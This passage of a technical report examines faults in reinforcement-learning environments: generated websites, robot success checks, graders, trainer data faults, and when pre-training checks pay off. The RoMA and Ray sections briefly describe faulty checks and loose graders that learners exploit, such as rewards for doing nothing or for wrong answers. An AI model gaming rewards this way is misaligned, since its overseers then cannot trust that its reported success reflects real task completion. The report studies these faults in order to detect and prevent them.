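The difference at step 400 would suggest that someone had changed the model, but the difference at the first step is only due to rounding. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore compare chaotic systems at the first step instead of allowing larger differences at later steps.

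To confirm that the comparison could detect a real change, they altered the shipped Acrobot in two ways, by giving the second link a mass of 1.3 and by selecting the equations with missing terms. The comparison detected both immediately, even at the shipped integration step. But comparing releases cannot reveal a fault that every release shares, such as Reacher's outdated fingertip position.

### Reward guidance from a model with the wrong mass

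Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also tested whether the energy formula could help a learner, and how much it mattered if the formula was wrong. They gave the learner extra reward for bringing Acrobot's energy *E* closer to *E*\*, the energy of the upright position. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the extra reward was:

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ(*s*) = −|*E*(*s*) − *E*\*|

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. They recovered the energy formula from simulated runs, with either the correct mass for the second link or one 10% to 300% too high.

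The learner always trained in the shipped Acrobot, with the correct mass. The error affected only the energy formula, scale and target of the extra reward. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained five learners for 120,000 steps under each condition and measured their performance without the extra reward.

| Source of the extra reward | Average return during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| None | −147.8 | −84.4 |
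| Correct mass | −91.3 | −84.5 |
| Mass 10% too high | −90.8 | −83.7 |
| Mass 30% too high | −88.6 | −85.3 |
| Mass 100% too high | −90.8 | −89.1 |
| Mass 300% too high | −100.5 | −88.1 |

A final return of −84.5 means the arm needed about 85 steps, or 17 seconds, to reach the required height. The guidance made learning much faster, and mass errors of up to 100% had little effect. Random formulas of similar complexity gave worse average returns than no guidance, so not just any extra reward would have helped.

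The small effect of the mass error isn't very surprising. With the correct mass, the energy is −19.6 when the arm hangs at rest and 19.6 when it is upright. With a mass 100% too high, the formula gives −34.3 and 34.3. In both cases, the learner gets extra reward for building up the swing. A 1999 theorem that Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael cite also guarantees that extra rewards of this form don't change which policy is best, though a wrong mass can make the guidance less helpful.

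Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael conclude that a training run is a poor way to detect such an error. But they did not train a learner in a simulator that used the wrong mass in its physics. The learner would have adapted its policy to a heavier link, and the theorem would not guarantee that this policy worked on a robot with a link of the correct mass.

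## Generated websites and robot tasks: checking environments made by AI

People wrote Acrobot and Reacher by hand, and researchers have had years to notice their faults. Language models now write training environments in large numbers, and usually nobody inspects each one. *MintAct* (2026) describes 3,348 phone and desktop environments, with about 16,300 tasks, that coding agents generated in an automated loop. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) mentions a collection of more than 45,000 coding environments.

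In these environments, an AI agent learns to complete tasks by clicking, typing or running code. Many imitate websites. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One lab researcher complained that everyone tends to "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they have a language model write the site and don't check the code closely. Several interviewees wanted the agent to succeed at each task at least occasionally, such as once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible.

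### What goes wrong on a generated website

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks and repairs generated websites before training. The researchers started with 500 sites of 15 to 30 pages each, including shops, banks and government services. Before repair, the average site had 12.4 defects, and 48.6% of the tasks had a known route to completion.

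The system represents each site by five parts:

- the pages, with their buttons and form fields
- the links between pages, which form the page graph
- a database of things such as products and orders
- markers, which specify the buttons that can change the database, the conditions for using them and the fields they can change
- the tasks, each with an instruction and a test for success

In one example, the agent has to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The site looked plausible but had four defects:

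| Defect | Repair |
|---|---|
| The cart page is missing | Add the page and link it to the product and checkout pages |
| The mouse costs $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page | Show the database price on both pages |
| "Add to cart" changes the page but not the cart | Make the button update the cart |
| The success test requires a placed order, but no button can place one | Add a working order button |

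### Can the agent get there from the home page?

Whether an agent can complete a task is a reachability question, like Gu's query about whether a car can reach its goal. A made-up shop website with five pages shows how a model checker can answer it.

| Page | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Open the mouse's page | Product page |
| Product | Add to cart | The mouse is in the cart |
| Product | Open the cart | Cart page |
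| Cart | Check out, if the mouse is in the cart | Checkout page |
| Checkout | Place the order | Confirmation page |

Each state consists of the current page and the cart's contents. In UPPAAL's notation, the query is `E<> Confirmation`. The search starts at Home with an empty cart and finds seven reachable states, including Confirmation. The shortest route to Confirmation takes five actions.

Now suppose "Add to cart" does not update the cart. The search finds only three states (Home, Product and Cart, all with an empty cart), so the query fails. Checking only the links would miss this fault, because every page still links to the next.

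A larger shop takes far more searching, because a cart that can hold any selection of 20 products has about a million possible contents. Zhang and colleagues limit routes to 40 actions, so when a search finds no route, a longer route may still exist.

Model checking of websites is not new. *Debugging of Web Applications with Web-TLR* (2011) describes a formal model of an online forum that shows some links only to users with the right permissions.

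### Exhaustive checks and GPT-4's judgement

Only some of the system's checks are exhaustive:

| What the system checks | Method |
|---|---|
| Links lead to existing pages, and every page is reachable from the home page | Fixed rules applied to every link and page |
| Data has valid types and ranges | Fixed rules applied to the whole database |
| Pages and markers refer to existing database fields | Fixed rules applied to every reference |
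| Pages have a sensible layout and the necessary elements | Judgement of GPT-4, a language model |
| Content is plausible | GPT-4's judgement |
| Details agree across pages | Comparison of values, with a similarity score for text |
| Each task has a route to completion | A search, or a route that GPT-4 proposes |

The paper describes the last check in two ways. In one, a program tries all available actions, as in the five-page example. In the other, GPT-4 proposes a route and then checks whether it works. A working route found by either method proves that the task is possible. But if GPT-4's route fails, that doesn't prove the task is impossible, because another route may work.

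Even the full search relies partly on a language model. Fixed rules control movement between pages, but when a button changes the database, a language model proposes the change and fixed rules accept or reject it. A button that worked during the check could therefore fail during training.

### Repairing the sites

The system prioritizes severe defects and those that affect other repairs. For example, it would add a missing cart page before repairing a checkout that depends on it. After each repair, it re-checks the affected tasks and markers, and pages up to one link away.

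Repair reduced the average number of defects to 3.3 and raised the share of tasks with a known route to 94.8%. In a sample of repaired sites, a separately written search found routes for 92.9% of tasks. According to the paper, the process stops only when every task has a route, but the 94.8% figure means it must sometimes stop earlier.

A repair could also make a site less realistic. If a task requires the agent to cancel an order that has already arrived, the system might add a button that no real shop would have. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, say that methods for checking correctness are well established, but researchers have paid less attention to how closely generated environments resemble real ones.

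### How many defects the system missed

Zhang and colleagues checked 80 unrepaired sites by hand and labelled 1,286 defects. They then measured the system's precision (the share of its reports that were correct) and recall (the share of labelled defects it found).

| Type of defect | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A link has no target | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Structural | A page lacks a menu | 91.2% | 86.7% |
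| Semantic | A price says "TBD" | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| Consistency | A product has two prices | 90.4% | 85.5% |
| Feasibility | A task needs a missing button | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| Marker | A button changes the wrong field | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| All | | 91.5% | 87.2% |

At this recall, the system would miss about 165 of the 1,286 defects, or two per site. Fixed rules alone had a precision of 96.1% but found only 39.4% of defects. A single GPT-4 checker found 66.7%, but more than a fifth of its reports were wrong.

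The system missed some symbolic defects even though it applies its fixed rules to every page and link. This may be because it checks a structured description that a program extracts from the site. If that description is wrong, even an exhaustive check can miss a fault.

### The effect on trained agents

Zhang and colleagues trained a small agent with different parts of the system switched off, then tested it on generated sites it had not seen.

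| Version | Tasks with a known route | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| No feasibility check | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| No validation of database changes | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| No reward for partial progress | 94.8% | 42.6% |

Removing the feasibility check had the largest effect in this table. Impossible tasks in the test sites could have caused some of the drop, but probably not all of it. Even if the test sites had the same share of impossible tasks as the training sites, the agent would have completed only 51% of the possible tasks, compared with 62% for the full system.

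The researchers also put individual defects back into repaired sites. Implausible content was common in the original sites but often did little harm, while missing buttons and inaccessible forms caused the largest drops in success.

The benefit partly carried over to tests that other researchers had built. On WebShop, a simulated shop, the success rate was 29.6% after training on unrepaired sites and 37.2% after training on repaired ones. It rose to 43.8% when the agent also received rewards for partial progress. On a set of more realistic tasks from WebArena, repair alone raised success from 12.4% to 14.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

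### Starting with a solution

Another approach is to plan the solution before building the environment. In *AutoWebWorld*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) have language models describe a website as a finite state machine and then build the site from that description. A breadth-first search finds routes to the goal states, and a program replays each route on the finished site and discards any that fail, for instance because a button does not work. This produced 11,663 working routes on 29 sites.

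The replay is necessary because the search examines only the state machine, not the finished site.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) applies a similar idea to office tasks. The system plans a valid solution, creates the necessary data and calculates the correct answer from that data. It also adds misleading records, but must leave at least one valid route. Even so, only 297 of 350 candidate tasks remained after checking and repair in one setting, and 280 of 350 in another.

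### RoMA: testing the success check

A task can be possible and still have a faulty success test. *RoMA* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to write 5,000 simulated tasks for robot arms, such as swapping a lemon and a tomato.

Each task has a success check, a function that returns "true" if the robot has completed the task. During reinforcement learning, the robot gets its reward only if the check returns "true". The coding agent also writes code that creates the solved scene and, usually, some known failures. The system then tests the check on each scene:

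| Scene | Correct result | Consequence of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | False | The robot can get a reward for doing nothing |
| Constructed goal | True | The robot can succeed without a reward |
| Known failure | False | The robot can get a reward for a failed attempt |

Suppose a check for the swapping task tests only the lemon's position. It gives the right results for the start and goal scenes, but it also accepts a scene in which the robot has moved the lemon and left the tomato where it was. Running the check on this known failure reveals the mistake.

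While writing the tasks, the coding agent received measurement reports on its drafts, and 12.9% of these reports flagged a faulty check. The agent revised 20.1% of the environments, or about 1,000, after such a report. In the final collection, 99.9% of environments satisfied all three conditions, but 13.9% (about 700) contained no known failures, so the third condition tested nothing in them.

The same agent writes the check and the scenes that test it, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests does not formally prove the check is correct.

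Meeting the three conditions also does not show that the robot can complete the task, because the code places the objects directly in their final positions. A task to put the lemon in a drawer that will not open could meet all three. The coding agent's tools separately measure whether the arm can reach relevant positions, but they do not search for a complete sequence of actions.

Increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 5,000 raised the robot's success rate on an unfamiliar benchmark from 11% to 56%. Hu and colleagues did not train a robot on environments with untested checks, so it is unclear how much the testing contributed.

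### Testing graders and proving conflicts

Automatic graders for language models' answers can have similar faults. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested graders for maths, tool use and programming before any training by comparing loose and strict versions on the same answers. The loose graders accepted many wrong answers, which simple learning programs came to favour. Ray did not train a language model.

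For some programming tasks, a computer can prove that the instructions and the tests conflict. For example, if the instructions ask for a list in ascending order but a test expects 3, 2, 1, no program can satisfy both. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses language models to translate the instructions and the tests separately into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean then checks whether the two translations conflict.

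Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted:

| Result on corrupted tasks | SpecGuard | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proved a conflict | 51.1% | None |
| Wrongly found no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Gave no verdict | 34.9% | None |

SpecGuard also raised false alarms on 6.0% of the original tasks, compared with 2.3% for the judge. Its proofs apply only to the translations, and a manual review found that 52 of 60 proofs used faithful translations.

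### How these faults differ from errors in physics

A modeller can usually reduce errors from rounding or long time steps by using more digits or shorter steps, but such changes cannot make an impossible task possible. If a shop website has no order button, an agent cannot place an order even with more time or more precise data, so someone has to change the site or the task.

The correct behaviour is also harder to define. Acrobot's energy has to follow a known equation, but the checker has to rely on the task description to decide whether a shop should let customers cancel a delivered order, and that description may be vague or wrong.

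Websites are often easier to search exhaustively than physical systems. A page changes when the agent clicks, so the checker does not have to approximate continuous motion. If the modeller limits the possible inputs and database contents, the number of states is finite.

Robot tasks can have both kinds of fault. RoMA's three conditions can reveal a check that ignores the tomato, but they do not test whether the simulator's integration step is short enough to accurately model contact between the gripper and the tomato.

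## What a fault costs when training does not reveal it

A developer who skips pre-analysis and relies on the learning curve, a graph of the reward over the course of training, may miss faults in the environment model. In the Acrobot experiment, for example, learners did well even when a wrong mass distorted their extra rewards. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly whether training reveals faults. They planted faults in the data passing between an environment and its trainer, the program that collects the learner's experience and updates the policy.

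### Nine hundred faulty training runs

The environment and the trainer often run as separate programs, sometimes on different machines, and exchange observations, actions and rewards. Gou and Lu changed some of these values in transit. They used four simulated tasks: Pendulum, the running robots HalfCheetah and Hopper, and Pusher, in which a seven-joint arm pushes an object to a goal. They trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm for robots.

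They planted 21 faults on three of the tasks and 23 on Hopper, where an episode can also end with a fall. The faults did the following:

- replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, with the previous step's value, or with the value from another copy of the environment
- rounded a value to a 16-bit number, which keeps about three significant digits
- limited actions to half their normal range
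- invented the end of an episode, left one out, or reported a time limit as a real ending
- skipped a step and made up the missing data

Two more faults affected only the trainer's log. One left out the first reward of each episode, and the other recorded each episode as one step shorter than it was.

Each fault changed either a single value, 1% of the values, or all of them. On Pendulum, Gou and Lu also tried 0.1% and 10%. They trained three policies for each combination, for a total of 900 runs with faulty data.

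### What the learning curves missed

Gou and Lu judged the learning curves in two ways. The first, a gain threshold, requires the reward to rise by a fixed amount during training, such as 500 points on Pendulum. The second compares the final reward with the average from ten fault-free runs and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than three standard deviations.

When a fault changed at most 10% of the values, the gain threshold caught at most 10% of runs on any task, and the comparison caught at most 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the gain threshold caught only 43% of runs on Pendulum, 35% on HalfCheetah, 48% on Hopper and 33% on Pusher.

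The Pendulum results show which faults got through. In these runs, the fault changed every value it could reach:

| Fault | Caught by gain threshold | Caught by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Observations rounded to 16 bits | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Observations one step old | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Actions one step old | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Time limits reported as real endings | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
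| Observations set to zero | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Rewards set to zero | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The learning curves exposed the faults that made the task almost impossible to learn. They were much worse at exposing rounding and out-of-date readings, the kinds of fault Gu planted in the car model.

A faulty log can make a failed run look perfect. When every reward was set to zero, the log showed a total of 0, the best possible score on Pendulum, but the policies actually scored between −1,639 and −1,196.

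### Why differences between seeds hide faults

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In reinforcement learning, it affects the policy's initial weights, the starting positions and the random actions the learner tries. Two fault-free runs with different seeds can therefore end with quite different rewards, and a fault is hard to see if its effect is no larger than this variation.

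| Task | Typical change in final reward from one wrong value | Standard deviation between seeds | Change needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 11 | 33 |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 146 | 438 |
| Hopper | 197 | 259 | 777 |
| Pusher | 0.7 | 1.9 | 5.7 |

One wrong value among more than 100,000 steps can change the result. It slightly changes the next update to the policy, so the learner chooses slightly different actions and then reaches different states. These differences grow, much like those in the double pendulum, until the run is as different as if it had used another seed. The final reward may be higher or lower.

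More runs help only if the fault shifts the average reward in one direction. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the approximate number of runs needed is:

runs with the fault = runs without it = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation therefore takes 64 training runs with the fault and 64 without. On HalfCheetah, where a run took Gou and Lu about 76 seconds, these runs would take 2.7 hours in total. If each run took a day, they would take 128 days of training. A developer whose simulation has an unknown fault also has no fault-free runs to compare with.

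For the same reason, judging the effect of a planted fault takes several training runs. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) criticises an earlier method for relying on a single run, since the result could be due to the random seed.

### Most of the policies were unharmed

Gou and Lu then tested every final policy for 50 episodes in a fault-free environment. Of the 900 runs with faulty data, 728 had passed both learning-curve checks. In 723 of these, the policy scored no more than three standard deviations below the average of the fault-free runs. The other five, all on Pendulum, scored lower, though an unlucky seed could explain some of them.

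The learning curves missed many faults, but most of those did little harm to the policy. Of the 111 policies that scored more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average, 106 had failed at least one of the two checks on the curves.

This is less reassuring for faults in the environment model. Gou and Lu had a correct environment for the final test, but a developer with a faulty simulation usually does not have one.

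The four tasks also give frequent rewards and use short state descriptions instead of camera images. Gou and Lu warn that similar faults could do more harm on tasks with rare rewards or long episodes, or on real robots.

### A record on each side

The most reliable check in the study was what Gou and Lu call a step ledger. One small program records what each environment sends and receives at every step, and another does the same at the trainer. Comparing the two records reveals the first difference, as in this made-up example:

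| Step | Value | Record at the environment | Record at the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,811 | Reward | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| 4,812 | Reward | −0.37 | 0 |

Gou and Lu used the ledger on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher. It caught all 585 runs with faulty data and located the first wrong value in each. A working ledger should catch every such fault, because they define these faults as differences between the two sides. It also raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault, and it added a median of 3% to the training time on Pendulum. It needs no fault-free run for comparison and also worked when the environment and trainer were on different machines.

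The ledger did not show the two log faults because the trainer had received the right data. A separate record kept at the environment showed both, because it listed each episode's length and total reward.

A fault inside the environment does not show up in either record. If a simulated link has a mass of 1.3 instead of 1, the environment calculates the wrong motion but sends it to the trainer correctly, so the values on both sides match. The same is true of Reacher's outdated fingertip position. Model checking can find some of these faults because it examines the rules that produce the motion, but it would miss a value that changes on the way to the trainer unless the formal model included that connection.

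### Two faults in published software

Gou and Lu also list faults of these kinds in widely used software. One affected a mode in Gymnasium 1.3 that starts a new episode in the same step that ends the old one. In every episode after the first in each copy of the environment, Gymnasium's statistics left out the first reward and counted one step too few. In a test with rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the total should have been 15 over five steps, but Gymnasium logged 14 over four. Version 1.4 fixed this.

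The other example was in PettingZoo 1.22, a library for environments with several learners. It converted some continuous actions to integers, so an action of 0.7 could become 0. Neither fault raised an error, but this one changed what happened in the environment, while the Gymnasium fault changed only the reported results.

### Repeated training

A developer who finds a fault after training usually has to correct it and train again. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, reproduced 11 faulty programs posted on Stack Overflow. Their median running time was just over two minutes, but the longest was 9.7 hours.

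Repeating the training once may not be enough. A developer who tests six possible causes with five seeds each would need 30 runs. At 310.8 seconds per run, the longest training time in Gu's study, these would take 2.6 hours.

The largest measured losses of time and computing come from training language models, a different kind of learning with similar silent faults. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such fault in the training of BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs. Copies of the same weights on different GPUs gradually drifted apart, but the usual measures of progress looked normal. Developers took 10 days, or about 92,000 GPU-hours, to notice the fault and another 9 days to repair the damage.

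Failures that appear late tend to waste more computing time. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a sample of 400 failed deep-learning programs on a Microsoft platform. Only 24% failed during model evaluation, but they used 81% of the sample's GPU time. On average, each used about 13 times as much as a program that failed at another stage.

### The search for the cause

Poor learning has many possible causes besides the environment. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) divides the faults specific to these programs into 11 types, such as too little exploration or a missed end of an episode. In its survey of 19 practitioners, 58% had encountered a missing or wrongly detected end of an episode. Thomas and colleagues later analysed 2,787 posts and added more types, including badly scaled rewards and episodes that always start in the same state. A developer who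 suspects the learning algorithm first could spend days adjusting it when the fault is in the simulator.

Bouchoucha and colleagues measured how hard it is to identify such faults by hand. They put five faults into a short learning program and gave it to 15 practitioners, who had 15 minutes to work out what was wrong and were told where the faults were. The participants identified an average of 0.87 faults, and six identified none. With an automatic diagnosis tool and 10 more minutes, they identified an average of 3.13. The average time per fault fell from 427 to 216 seconds, though the participants also knew the program better by then.

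These faults were in the learning program, so the measurements are only a rough guide to how long it would take to find a fault in an environment model, and in a real project nobody marks where the fault is.

Searches in large projects can take much longer. In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 428 failures on a platform for training language models and found that engineers had to read logs by hand in 89.9% of cases. According to Wen and colleagues, failures that users reported to the platform's engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose. Most of these failures were crashes, so the users at least knew something was wrong.

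### Invalid comparisons and failures on the real machine

An undetected fault can also invalidate a comparison between learning methods. Suppose each step deducts 1 point, and a researcher records one method's results with the faulty Gymnasium statistics and another's with a correct counter. If both methods need 85 steps, the first will appear to need only 84 in most episodes. This small difference could decide which method looks better. Once the fault was discovered, the researcher would have to recalculate the results, and anyone who had relied on them might have to repeat work.

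If the fault is in the simulated physics or sensors, the first sign of it may be a real robot that behaves badly. A developer would then have to rule out faults in the robot's software as well as errors in the policy and the simulation. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 364 faults in how robot programs interact with each other, with devices and with their surroundings. The 121 that it analysed affected perception, planning and movement.

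AI models can do only part of this repair work so far. In *RoboBugBench* (2026), leading models repaired 24–36% of 33 real faults in robot software on their first attempt. They repaired 67% of the faults that made a program stop, but only 22% of those that showed up in the robot's behaviour.

### Scripted policies and invariant checks

Some simple tests can find faults in an environment without a formal model. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends running a few scripted policies before training, including one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that is deliberately bad. If the results are impossible, the environment is wrong. For a simulated car, the tests might look like this:

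| Scripted policy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Do nothing from a standstill | The car stays where it is |
| Drive straight at a wall | The simulator reports a collision |
| Follow a known safe route | The car reaches the goal and gets the reward |
| Act at random | The car almost never gets the maximum reward |

Even a few of these tests can be effective. In the earlier example of two vehicles driving towards each other, a sensing period of 2 seconds missed 67% of collisions. Three head-on test drives with random starting distances would have about a 96% chance of showing at least one missed collision.

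An invariant check tests a condition that should hold at every step. Bista's examples from a simulated drone network are that every battery level stays between 0 and 1 and that the network never serves more users than exist. These checks can reveal faults that a total reward would hide, such as packet counters that do not reset with each episode. Bista also recommends recording the age of each observation and checking the environment before adjusting the learning algorithm.

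Software can infer some invariants from training programs that work correctly. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues did this for deep learning and used the invariants to detect 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration. One of the invariants would have required the copied weights in BLOOM-176B to stay the same on every GPU.

But like the physical-law test, these checks cover only the runs someone tries, so they can miss a crash that only a rare combination of actions triggers. A car with the wrong mass could also pass all four tests in the table.

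### When checking first pays

The value of a check depends on how often it finds a fault and how much that saves. Let *C* be the cost of the check, *p* the chance that the model has a fault, *d* the chance that the check finds it, and *L* the cost that early discovery avoids. The check saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it pays if:

*C* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Dividing by *L* gives the minimum value for the two chances multiplied together:

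*p* × *d* > *C* ÷ *L*

In Gu's car experiment, checking took 3 seconds and training took 310.8 seconds. With those times, checking saves time on average if it finds a fault in more than 3 ÷ 310.8, or about 1%, of models. If one model in 20 has a fault and the check finds half of these faults, it finds a fault in 2.5% of models. The check then saves an average of 7.8 seconds of training per model and takes 3 seconds.

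The minimum depends on how much training time the fault would have wasted. It rises to about 10% if the developer would have noticed the fault after a tenth of the training, because early discovery then saves only 31 seconds. It falls to 0.03% if the developer would have repeated the training 30 times to find the cause.

Harmless faults should not count towards *p*. In Gou and Lu's study, only about one faulty run in eight produced a clearly worse policy. If the same were true of the car model, the 2.5% would shrink to 0.3%, and the 3-second check would no longer be worthwhile. But that proportion depends on the faults and doses they chose, so it may be quite different for modelling faults.

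If the check wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound models and each false alarm takes an hour to investigate, false alarms add about 180 seconds per check on average. This raises the minimum from 1% to 59%.

It usually makes sense to run the simpler tests first. If 10% of models have a fault and scripted policies find 60% of those faults, only about 4% of models still have one when the model checker runs. A model checker is more useful if it finds the faults that the simpler tests miss.

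### The labour of building the formal model

The 3 seconds do not include the time to write the formal model. Gu used one UPPAAL model for both training and checking, but for most training environments someone would have to write a separate formal model.

Suppose this takes 16 hours, or two working days. The table treats an hour of computing and an hour of work as equally expensive:

| Cost avoided by finding the fault early | Minimum *p* × *d* if the model exists | Minimum *p* × *d* if someone has to build it |
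|---|---|---|
| One training run of 310.8 seconds | 1% | Impossible |
| Thirty such runs (2.6 hours) | 0.03% | Impossible |
| A 34.7-hour diagnosis | 0.002% | 46% |
| A week of training | 0.0005% | 10% |

"Impossible" means that the minimum is above 100%, so building the formal model would cost more than it saved even if the simulation model certainly had a fault and the check certainly found it. An hour of work usually costs much more than an hour on a single computer, which makes the case for building a formal model even weaker, but an hour on a large cluster can cost far more than an hour of work.

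A formal model can still pay if people use it many times. If building it costs *M* and they use it for *k* training projects, the condition becomes:

*M* + *k* × *C* < *k* × *p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose *p* × *d* is 5% for each new project. If each fault wastes only one 310.8-second run, it takes about 4,600 projects to recover the 16 hours of work, which is more than the number of scenarios in CommonRoad. If someone also spends a working day searching for each fault, 40 projects are enough. Both figures assume that new projects keep bringing new faults, because a fault in a part that all the projects share has to be found only once.

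Teams sometimes reject this kind of modelling because it takes too much work. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) say that building a physics-based model of a building takes substantial effort, which can be hard to justify for older buildings. They instead trained their learner on data from the real cooling systems, and it reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at another.

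At the other extreme, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) use formal verification to check how a language model's training is divided among thousands of processors. They say silent errors there could waste millions of GPU-hours. If an error would waste a million GPU-hours and *p* × *d* is only 1%, a check is worth running if it takes up to 10,000 GPU-hours.

AI may also reduce the labour. At Amazon, Wen and colleagues have a coding agent choose and run checks on language-model training, while a person approves its plans and confirms each problem. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. If an agent could cut the work of building a formal model from 16 hours to one, the chance of avoiding a 34.7-hour diagnosis would need to be only about 3%, rather than 46%, for the work to break even on time. Someone would still have to check that the agent's model matched the environment.
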